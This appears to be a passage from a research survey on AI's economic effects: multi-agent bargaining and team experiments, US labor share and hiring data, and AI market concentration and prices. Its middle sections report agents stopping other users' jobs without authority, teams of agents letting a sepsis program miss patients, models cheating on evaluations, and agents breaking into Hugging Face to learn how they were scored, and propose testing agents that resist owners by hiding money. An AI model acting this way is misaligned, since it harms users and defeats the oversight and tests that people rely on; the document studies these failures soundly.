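| A computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

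With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more total value, but some users lost their work to an agent that had no authority over it.

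In the group bookings, agents often paid before reading their messages. Someone had sent the special request to the paying agent in at least 94% of the completed bookings, but the agent had read it before paying in only 47% to 67% of them. Another Claude model judged that Claude agents also made unfounded claims about people in more than half of the runs.

Simple rules fixed many of these failures. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honored the request in 73% of the cases it had previously failed, compared with about 46% when they reran those cases without the block. In the clinic, firmer instructions about booking raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%. This was higher than the coordinator's rate, though the coordinator did not get the same instructions.

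These results are a serious problem for the idea that agents will resolve conflicts by themselves, but they only partly test Krier's proposal. Coase's argument assumes that people have clear rights and can pay each other to give them up. The researchers sharing the computing budget had no way to pay one another to wait. A price for computing time might have worked better than messages, because an agent could respond to a price without persuading anyone.

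The remedies also affect who decides whose needs come first. A coordinator can weigh everyone's needs, but whoever runs it sets the priorities, and the same is true of a platform that writes the rules for everyone's agents. Making bargaining easy for everyone might therefore depend on a few powerful intermediaries. Paliskara and colleagues also warn that no one may be in charge of systems that arise without a designer.

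### Teams of agents inside one firm

Agents with the same employer have a common goal, but they can still do worse together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

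No program could meet both goals. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and even a perfect program would have to treat 27 of those 28, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal would go unmet.

A single agent leaned toward catching cases, while a team of one manager and eight programmers leaned toward saving money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

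More capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm can't tell how its team of agents will behave from testing one agent, or from testing a team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Each programmer on a team wrote one part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice the patients it missed or try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation fits the news task less well.

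Giving agents group chats and having them review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. An independent ethics lead also helped in a separate test where teams wrote consulting proposals.

The owner in the sepsis task never said which goal mattered more. Replacing one agent with nine copies of the same model changed which goal took priority, so a hospital could switch from favoring patients to favoring its budget without any person deciding to. This can happen without any agent having a bad motive or facing a stronger competitor. It is a small, measurable case of the drift that Christiano and Critch describe on a much larger scale.

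### Cheating and ends nobody gave

The most direct way for an AI agent to pursue a stated goal harmfully is to cheat, using unintended or unauthorized means. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its tests of what models can do. A firm that chooses an agent by its test scores could therefore be misled, because a model that seems to have completed a difficult task may only have exploited the test.

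If weaker models also cheat more, people with a worse agent would have one that is less honest as well as worse at bargaining, which would add to the inequality that Project Deal found. Even at a cheating rate of 1%, a firm whose agents did 10,000 tasks a day would have 100 cases a day to catch. Tests alone don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, though, because it may offer fewer or more chances to cheat.

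There is far less evidence of agents pursuing goals that nobody gave them. In Project Vend, the AI agents acting as chief executive and shopkeeper sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", which nobody had asked for, but firmer instructions stopped it. In Project Deal, an agent bought itself 19 ping-pong balls because its user had told it to buy itself something. The agents did not try to keep money or gain influence in either case.

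In the most worrying case, OpenAI agents in a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. Nobody had asked them to find that out, although they presumably cared about it because of their assigned task.

Shop experiments could test more directly for goals of this kind. The argument about drift depends on whether owners can withdraw money and replace managers, and researchers could test both in a simulation such as Vending-Bench. Halfway through the simulated year, the owner would ask for half the balance or announce that another agent was taking over. If the agent resisted by hiding money or inventing reasons to delay, researchers could check whether it did so to reach the profit target or for some other purpose.

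## What pay, hiring and income data show so far

Workers now receive a smaller share of what US businesses produce than at any time since records began in 1947. The decline started about two decades before generative AI came into wide use, so AI is unlikely to have caused most of it. Hiring data are a better test of AI's effect, because researchers can compare jobs that AI does well with jobs it does badly. These data suggest that employers are hiring fewer young people in some occupations, but they don't suggest a general loss of work.

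### A record low

The US labor share stayed around 63% through the late twentieth century, according to *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a Liberty Street Economics article by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The share began a long decline in the early 2000s, steadied in the 2010s and fell again after the pandemic. A chart by Phillips in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows that the highest quarterly figure was 66.2%, in 1960.

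The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put the labor share for the second quarter of 2026 at 52.8%, a record low (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It also called its first third-quarter estimate, 53.0%, a record low, because it had by then revised the second-quarter figure upward. In December it lowered the third-quarter estimate to 52.7%. The Bureau's indexes of labor costs and prices imply about 53.2% for the second quarter on the latest data and about 53.9% for the third quarter of 2025, so the share fell by roughly 1.2 percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

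Jared Bernstein, an economist who writes as econjared, gives a formula in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that helps explain the drop:

change in labor share = growth in hourly pay − inflation − growth in output per hour

In the year to the third quarter, hourly pay including benefits rose 4.2%, output per hour rose 2.4%, and the prices of what businesses produced rose about 4%. Together, these changes imply a fall in the labor share of about 2.2% of its own level, or 1.2 percentage points, which matches the actual fall. Productivity growth was close to its long-run average, so the unusual part was inflation. In the second quarter, when oil prices pushed up inflation, business prices rose at an annual rate of 7% and hourly pay at only 3%. Corporate profits rose by $384 billion that quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits,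 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

Some of last year's fall may therefore reverse if pay catches up with prices. But the share never regained its pre-pandemic level after the inflation of 2021 and 2022.

A smaller share has not meant lower pay. Hourly pay still rose 0.7% over the year after adjusting for consumer prices. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) reports that median household income was 39% higher in 2024 than in 1984 after inflation, a gain of only about 0.8% a year.

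### Why another measure gives 49.6%

By a different official measure, which divides employees' earnings, including benefits, by gross domestic income, the labor share for the third quarter was 49.6%. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

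The two measures cover different parts of the economy and treat the self-employed differently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measure covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of US output. It counts part of self-employed people's income as pay, by assuming that they earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector. The 49.6% is employees' pay as a share of gross domestic income, which covers the whole economy, so a self-employed plumber's earnings count as income but not as pay. Gross domestic income also includes the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves, which involves almost no labor.

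Both measures also count depreciation, the income needed to replace equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete. Spending this money on anything else would run down the country's capital. Suppose an economy's $100 of income consists of $50 in employees' pay, $6 in self-employment income, $17 in depreciation and $27 in profits, interest, rent and taxes.

| Measure | Labor share |
| --- | --- |
| Employees' pay only | 50% |
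| Employees' pay plus two-thirds of self-employment income | 54% |
| The same, with depreciation taken out of total income | 65% |

AI makes this distinction more important because chips become obsolete within a few years. If the economy produced $3 more and spent all of it on replacing chips, the second measure would fall from 54% to about 52.4%, even though owners and workers would have the same amount to spend as before. The third measure would stay at 65%.

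Tax avoidance distorts the figures too. Suppose a consultant who owns a firm used to take $300,000 a year as salary. After reorganizing the firm to save tax, the consultant takes $100,000 as salary and $200,000 as profit. The labor share falls, but the consultant does the same work for the same money. Bernstein cites an estimate by the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that such changes account for about a third of the decline since 2000. In a November speech, Governor Barr accepted that reclassified income explains part of the fall but said a downward trend remains after adjusting for it (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026).

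### Where the rest of the income went

In *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, an article for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Long (2026) disputes the assumption that shareholders received whatever workers lost. The table gives Long's figures for growth between the first quarters of 2015 and 2026, not adjusted for inflation.

| Type of income | Growth |
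| --- | --- |
| Profits that companies kept | 168% |
| All corporate profits after tax | 113% |
| Rental income, including homeowners' assumed rent | 92% |
| Taxes on production and imports | 87% |
| Wages and salaries | 68% |
| Dividends and interest from private enterprises | 52% |

Long is right that some of the income went to governments and homeowners, and that payouts to investors grew more slowly than wages. But profits that a company keeps still belong to its shareholders, who can sell their shares for more if the company invests the money well. Rental income also comes from owning property. The figures therefore support the view that income has shifted from work toward property, though much of it has not reached shareholders as cash. Kept profits also give managers more money to invest as they choose, and so more influence over what the economy produces.

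### Whether AI caused the decline

A country's labor share can fall in two ways. Suppose hospitals pay out 80% of their income to workers, factories pay out 40%, and each makes up half the economy, for an overall share of 60%. If factories grow to three-quarters of the economy, the overall share drops to 50% even though both industries still pay out the same percentages. It also drops to 50% if both industries stay the same size but each pays out 10 percentage points less.

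The New York Fed's economists separated these effects for 14 sectors, using wages and salaries without benefits. They found that the decline in the labor share between 2019 and 2024 came from changes within industries, as it did from 1999 to 2004 and from 2007 to 2012. The labor share's path after the pandemic also resembled its path around the recessions before 2000, when it rose in the recession, fell during the recovery and rose again later in the expansion.

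This makes it unlikely that the growth of technology companies with few employees caused the decline. AI could still have contributed, because a bank or hospital that automated its office work would lower the labor share within its own industry. The better evidence that AI was not the cause is that the labor share also declined this way in earlier cycles, without AI. However, the comparison ends in 2024, before most firms could use capable AI agents, and the labor share has since fallen further instead of recovering.

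Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, also thinks the cause mostly predates the AI boom. He says the productivity gains behind today's profits came largely before it, from a decade of ordinary automation, investment and cost cutting, including slower hiring after companies took on too many people following the pandemic (Roytburg, 2026, *'I don't think there's a floor'*). Michael Feroli of JPMorgan, quoted by Phillips, finds that nonfinancial companies' return on capital rose to a higher level after the pandemic, which also fits a cause that predates most business use of AI. Still, Daco does not expect the decline to stop at 50% if the gains keep going to a small number of firms.

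Productivity figures so far are consistent with Daco's view. Output per hour has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compared with 2.2% a year since 1947. The Bureau revised its estimate of annualized growth in the third quarter of 2026 from 3.6% to 4.9% within a month, so a single quarter is weak evidence. Nonfinancial corporations are a possible exception. Their output per hour rose 5.0% over the year and their profit per unit of output rose 18.7%, while their labor cost per unit fell. Several years like that would be hard to explain as a normal business cycle. In manufacturing, output per hour fell 0.1%.

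### Data centers in place of other investment

AI could weaken workers' position even if it never did anyone's job. Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that a typical large data center for training AI costs $8.2 billion. Once built, it employs 50 to 150 people. The average US worker works with about $700,000 worth of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, so the same money spent elsewhere would equip more than 10,000 workers.

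Van Nieuwerburgh expects the largest AI and cloud companies to spend over $10 trillion on data centers through 2032. Krugman estimates that this capital will employ about ten million fewer people than it would have in other uses. He expects this to lower wages and weaken workers' bargaining power, not to put ten million more people out of work.

The argument works only if data centers replace other investment. Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, shows that business investment in information technology has risen as a share of the economy since the start of 2023, while all other investment has fallen. AI companies borrow heavily, which pushes up interest rates and makes houses, offices and factories more expensive to finance. AI companies are less sensitive to interest rates because their chips lose value quickly. Other investment rose during the 1990s technology boom, mostly because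 foreigners supplied much of the money. Krugman sees no similar inflow now.

Data centers also compete with other businesses for electricity and memory chips. Liberty Street Economics (2026) reported in May that AI demand had been raising prices for two years and that consumers were starting to pay more for electronics. Krugman's charts show that the two kinds of investment moved in opposite directions, but not how much of the decline in other investment had different causes.

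The effect on wages would probably be much smaller than one might expect from the figure of ten million workers. At $700,000 each, about 160 million workers work with $112 trillion in capital, and losing $10 trillion would reduce that by 9%. If capital earns 40% of income and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is one, wages would fall by about 4%. Even 4% may be too high, since some of the other investment would have worn out by 2032.

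The number of people who work in a data center is also a poor measure of how AI affects demand for workers. A power station employs few people but supplies factories that employ many. Data centers could likewise support jobs elsewhere if businesses use AI to make their staff more productive. But if businesses use it to replace staff, Krugman's estimate omits most of the harm. Crowding out would also fade if the building boom ended, so it would not by itself make people economically irrelevant.

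### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of AI in hiring data comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI can do. By July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to the least exposed ones. A November update put the decline at 16%. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

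Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared occupations within the same firm at the same time, so a company-wide hiring freeze cannot explain the pattern. This comparison does not rule out a slump in particular occupations. Software companies, for example, hired heavily in 2021 and cut back when interest rates rose, but the pattern remained when the economists left out technology firms and computer occupations. The pattern was also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. Pay changed little.

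Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) found something similar by comparing firms. They studied résumés and job advertisements covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its business. Junior employment at adopters began to fall relative to other firms in early 2023 and was nearly 8% lower six quarters later, mostly because adopters hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more of them. Firms that advertise for AI specialists may differ from others in ways that also affect junior hiring, but the finding is more convincing because a different comparison gave a similar result.

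Neither result means that young people are out of work. In March 2026, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory used the US government's monthly household survey to compare workers in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with workers in occupations with no meaningful AI use. They measured exposure partly by what people use Claude for. Unemployment had not risen systematically faster in the exposed group since late 2022. People aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, but this result was only just statistically significant.

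The unemployment result is less reassuring than it seems. Graduates who cannot find programming jobs are not counted as unemployed programmers if they work in a café, stay at university or stop looking.

### Small effects elsewhere

Danish data show that AI chatbots have had almost no effect on the pay or hours of people who use them at work. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including software development, teaching and customer support, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people who had adopted chatbots with those who had not, before and after the chatbots arrived, and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. Users reported saving only about 3% of their working time, which makes a large effect on pay unlikely.

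Executives mostly report no effect either. Storm's *Russell's Teapot* cites a 2026 survey of about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues. About 80% reported no measurable effect of AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

These results are compatible with a sharp fall in junior hiring. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 20 of them young people in exposed occupations. If it employed 16% fewer of those young people, it would have about three fewer employees, and its chief executive might reasonably report no effect. The Danish comparison starts with people who already had jobs, so it cannot show what happened to applicants whom nobody hired. It also covers the effects of chatbots only through 2024, and Danish employers may respond differently from American ones.

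Recent data show a weak but not alarming US labor market. *Workers' Share Of U.S. Income Hits 1929 Low* (Prior, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. They had added an average of 47,000 jobs a month over three months, which economists consider enough to keep the labor market stable. Unemployment fell to 4.0%, but partly because people left the labor force. Transport and warehousing lost 12,600 jobs, while health care gained about 24,500. Job losses caused mainly by office AI would probably look different, since most warehouse work is physical.

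### A falling reward for skill in Beijing

*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that employers there offered more skilled jobs but lower pay, the opposite of the American pattern. The researchers analyzed almost 5 million online job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. They had five language models rate each occupation's exposure to AI and averaged the ratings by neighborhood. They then compared how advertised pay changed after ChatGPT's release in neighborhoods that had been more and less exposed in 2018.

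Pay fell about 13% for each standard deviation of exposure to AI. Additional schooling also raised pay less in more exposed neighborhoods. The researchers think AI made skilled tasks easier, so more people could do them, while educated workers kept moving into districts with fewer valuable tasks. If so, AI narrowed inequality by lowering pay at the top, as happens in Autor and Thompson's model when software automates an occupation's hardest task.

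The effect on pay may be real, but the evidence that AI caused it is weak. The estimated effect was largest in 2023, at about 17.5%, even though OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China and the main Chinese chatbots opened to the general public only in August that year. By 2024 the estimate was about 10% and could have been due to chance. Average pay in the most exposed neighborhoods had also peaked in 2021, when the government was tightening rules for technology companies. He and colleagues controlled for this crackdown, the pandemic and the property slump, and still found an effect. But the timing suggests that a downturn in Beijing's technology industry could still explain part of it. Advertised pay can also fall because employers advertise different jobs, even if no existing worker takes a pay cut.

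If AI did reduce demand for skilled work in both countries, differences in how employers set pay might explain why the effects differ. Some employers may lower pay and hire as many people as before, while those that cannot easily lower pay hire fewer. A study that measured only jobs or only pay could miss the effect. Tracking individual workers and applicants over time in each country would test this explanation.

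### Telling automation from irrelevance

Ordinary automation can lower labor's share of income, shrink an occupation and shut out beginners, as it has many times before. So economists would have to look outside the automated jobs to tell whether human work is losing its importance altogether.

| What to measure | Ordinary automation | Approach of economic irrelevance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People displaced by AI | Most eventually find work at similar pay | Each new job pays less relative to average income, or people stop working |
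| Pay in jobs AI cannot yet do | Rises because those workers are scarce | Stops keeping up with the economy as machines reach those jobs too |
| Companies that expand | Hire more people | Add computers and robots but few people |
| Output per hour across the economy | Grows at roughly its usual rate | Speeds up for years in most industries |
| Labor share after depreciation | Levels off | Keeps falling, in booms as well as recessions |

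No single measure can show whether people are still needed in the economy. In Restrepo's model, for example, pay can keep rising while labor's share of income shrinks toward zero, so rising wages would not prove that people were still needed. Monopolies or weak unions could also lower the labor share, so a fall would not prove that people were no longer needed. The combination to watch for is fast growth in most industries with little extra hiring, together with a falling labor share after correcting for depreciation, self-employment and tax changes.

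Current US productivity data match the first column better. The hiring data are ambiguous. Business output has grown 2.7% a year since late 2019 while hours worked have grown only 0.4%, but an aging population and limits on immigration can hold down hours even when employers want more workers. If employers do want more workers, they should be competing for staff and raising pay, yet average hourly earnings rose only 3.0% in the year to November, less than inflation.

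Strikes and sudden labor shortages offer a more direct test of whether the economy needs people. Economists could measure how much output a company loses when a tenth of its staff stops working, and repeat the measurement as the company automates. If the loss shrinks across many companies, including those in power, hospitals, transport and food production, the economy is becoming able to run without people. A smaller loss in only a few companies is weaker evidence, because people may still be essential elsewhere.

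## Who supplies AI and who uses it

As of late 2026, a handful of companies make the best AI models, but rivals catch up within months, and the price of any given level of ability falls quickly. Much of the profit goes to one company that designs chips. AI use is spreading fast, though it is much more common in rich countries, among educated workers and at large firms.

### Why the industry might concentrate

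*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes several forces that could leave AI in the hands of a few companies, including the cost of training. The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million in 2023, and spending on computing for leading models had been roughly tripling every year. At that pace, the cost would rise about 280-fold in five years. Running a trained model costs much less than training it, and the same model can edit text, check code and plan holidays. A company with many customers and products can therefore spread its training costs much further than a small one.

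Newcomers also struggle to get data and staff. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of US news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, so a new company can no longer gather text as freely as the early ones did. Talented researchers want to work where computing power is plentiful, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move.

A leading AI developer can also use its AI to develop the next one, as Barr noted. Korinek and Vipra think this could lead to a monopoly unless progress becomes too difficult.

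This feedback does not necessarily lengthen the follower's delay. If each lab's progress depends only on how good its own AI is, a lab three months behind reaches each stage three months after the leader. But the gap in capability grows as progress speeds up. With a three-month lead, the leader's AI is 19% more capable if AI doubles in ability every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

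Fierce competition among AI companies today does not rule out a monopoly later. Internet platforms also competed hard and lost money for years, until most gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra see one large difference between the two cases. A social network becomes more useful as other people join, whereas a ChatGPT user gains little from other users.

### Why it might stay competitive

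Goldstein and Salib argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) that it costs far less to match a leading AI model six months later than to build it first. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard halves every eight months, which would cut the cost to an eighth after two years. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a better one in late 2024 for just over $5 million, although that figure excludes the cost of the research that made it possible.

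Extra computing also brings diminishing returns. In the scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, ten times as much computing reduces a model's error in predicting text by only about 11%. Goldstein and Salib conclude that cheaper models will stay nearly as good as the best. But small differences in error can matter a lot in long tasks. An agent that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its steps completes a 100-step job 37% of the time. Halving the error rate to 0.5% raises this to 61%, an improvement some customers would pay much more for.

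The two papers disagree less about costs than it seems. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a model that costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, and brings in over $10 billion. These can be treated as figures for a whole market with $10 billion in revenue, in which every firm trains its own model.

| Firms | Training | Running | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1 billion | $5 billion | $6 billion |
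| 2 | $2 billion | $5 billion | $7 billion |
| 5 | $5 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |

This market is a natural monopoly by the textbook definition, because one firm could serve it at the lowest total cost. But five firms can cover their costs, which leaves plenty of room for competition. If training costs rise to $3 billion per firm and nothing else changes, two firms would need $11 billion between them to cover their costs, so only one can survive. If the market also triples, five can survive again.

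The number of firms therefore depends on whether revenue keeps up with training costs. OpenAI's revenue has grown at about the pace needed. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that third-quarter revenue was almost three times as high as a year earlier.

Price competition could still drive firms out of the market. If all five sold the same product, they could undercut one another until prices barely covered the cost of running the models, and none would recover its training costs. Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024 that prices were already close to this level. Goldstein and Salib reply that the products differ. Some people prefer Claude's manner, others find ChatGPT better at mathematics, and many may be willing to pay for both.

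Goldstein and Salib also doubt that the company with the most users will have the best data. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This depends more on good problems than on records of customers' chats. But the argument may be becoming weaker. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies an area where closed models could dominate, possibly because their makers can train them directly on user feedback.

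### How many leaders, and how easily customers leave

The market for generative AI has moved away from monopoly since 2023. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models, together had 69% of the market. By November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4. The leaders were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

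The leading group has not grown much since. Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the provider. xAI's rise shows that a very rich founder can enter the market, but not that most others can. The leaders also share some backers with their competitors. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI while developing its own models. Goldstein and Salib point out that these investors do not own the start-ups outright and often quarrel with them.

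Software developers can change suppliers easily. To try a new Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the programmer Simon Willison used a general command that works with any service that accepts OpenAI's format, and gave it little more than the service's address and the model's name (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Switching takes longer for a company with agents built around one model, because it has to test them all again first. Ordinary users often stay with their current service out of habit, and Korinek and Vipra add that a flat monthly fee discourages people from subscribing to several services. They suggest subscriptions that cover several companies' models.

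### The price of the same ability

Studies of AI prices seem to contradict one another because they measure different things. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares three measures between February 2024 and October 2026.

| Measure | Change per year |
| --- | --- |
| Price of a fixed level of ability | Down 71% |
| Average price that customers paid | Down 17% |
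| Posted price of a model already on sale | No fall |

Companies usually lower the price of a given ability by releasing a new model, either a better one at a similar price or an equally good one at a lower price, and customers move to it. They rarely cut the price of an existing model. If the price of a given ability falls 71% a year, work that cost $10 costs $2.90 a year later and 84 cents after two years. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds the same pattern between January 2025 and July 2026, when the average posted price rose by about 7% a year while the price of a given ability fell.

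*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price of a million tokens fell 600-fold, from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, even though the newer model is far better. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score and the subject. The fastest falls were recent, and Epoch AI did not assume they would last.

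New models can be cheap and still have serious gaps. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, the company's flagship from eleven weeks earlier, which cost five times as much. Luna did better on 7 of 10 tests of professional and agentic work, but on a test of finding details in very long texts, it scored 41% and GPT-5.5 scored 82%.

Falling prices are strong evidence for diffusion when people need AI for a task with a fixed standard. A small shop that wants correct accounts gains nothing from a better model once a cheap one can do them. Lawsuits, negotiations and financial trading are different, because the result depends on how good the other side's AI is. In Anthropic's market experiment, people with the weaker model got worse deals, even though that model was capable. Barr raises the possibility that workers with the most advanced and expensive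 models could similarly outdo those with basic ones. The average price paid has fallen much more slowly than the price of a given level of ability, which suggests that many customers spend most of the saving on better AI.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models limit what the leading companies can charge, because any firm with the hardware can download one and run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their delay as the number of days between the release of the first closed model on sale that scored at least as well and the public release of the open model's weights.

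| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The delay grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

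Other measures put open models further behind. Epoch AI estimates that the delay has averaged four months since January 2026, using data through May; its earlier estimate was three. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. One likely reason is that some developers train their models, deliberately or not, on questions similar to the public ones. If so, the secret tests better predict how a model will do on new work.

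An open model can also look closer to the best closed models at its release than it does weeks later. On the day Kimi K3.1 Pro was released, Willison reported that it scored 55 on another index, three points below the best closed model and ahead of three other leading closed models. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index. Some of the change could come from the index, because its tests change between versions.

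A delay of three to ten months is short enough to support Goldstein and Salib's main claim. A company can charge a high price for what only its newest model can do, but not for long. How much this limits the company's economic power depends on how valuable the newest abilities are. Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

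These comparisons use models that customers can buy. Some labs have stronger unreleased models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the matched scores earlier in private. If a lab uses a model internally for four months before selling it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after that, the open-weight model is seven months behind. The lab can spend those months on research, where Korinek and Vipra expect a lead to matter most.

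Anyone can download an open-weight model, but few people can run a large one. Amazon Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1.1 terabytes of memory, which requires at least 14 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Most people and small firms would have to rent that equipment or pay someone else to run the model. Open weights let many hosting companies compete to offer the same model, which takes much more power away from the company that trained it than from whoever owns the computers.

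The supply of good open-weight models also depends heavily on China. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable, so the immediate effect on open-weight models may be small. But if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, that would set open-weight models back by about three months, the gap between Kimi and Ergo by Raschka's figures.

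### Who owns the computers and who keeps the money

Private companies own most of the world's large AI computing systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers about 500 of them. Companies' share of the total computing performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities shrank. The United States had about 75% of the performance and China 15%. These are rough estimates because the data cover only a minority of existing capacity.

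The market for AI chips is more concentrated than the market for models. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for graphics chips in data centers. This figure excludes Google's own AI chips, a different type that DeepMind uses to train its models. Making advanced chips also depends on a few near-monopolies, such as TSMC, which manufactures chips for Nvidia, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them.

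Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). It kept 56 cents of every dollar it took in. In the same quarter, OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in.

This suggests that most of the rent from AI now goes to companies that control scarce hardware, while AI developers lose much of theirs to competition. Users benefit from that competition because OpenAI's investors pay part of the cost of serving them. Growiec and colleagues also predicted that hardware would earn more than software, but they assumed full competition. Nvidia's margin is too high for a fully competitive market and probably reflects both a chip shortage and a lack of good substitutes.

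OpenAI may be stronger than the comparison suggests. A company that spends heavily on research and on training its next model can report a loss even if its existing models bring in more than they cost to run. Goldstein and Salib think this probably explains most of the leading labs' losses. Nvidia's profit is also less secure than it looks, because part of it comes from customers who are spending investors' money. If those investors stopped funding unprofitable AI companies, Nvidia would lose sales.

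High profits should attract competitors, and Google, AMD and Intel are trying to take business from Nvidia. If they succeed, chips will become cheaper, and Nvidia's excess profits will shrink or go to suppliers of another scarce input, such as electricity or manufacturing capacity. Nvidia's revenue doubled over the year, so there is little sign of this yet.

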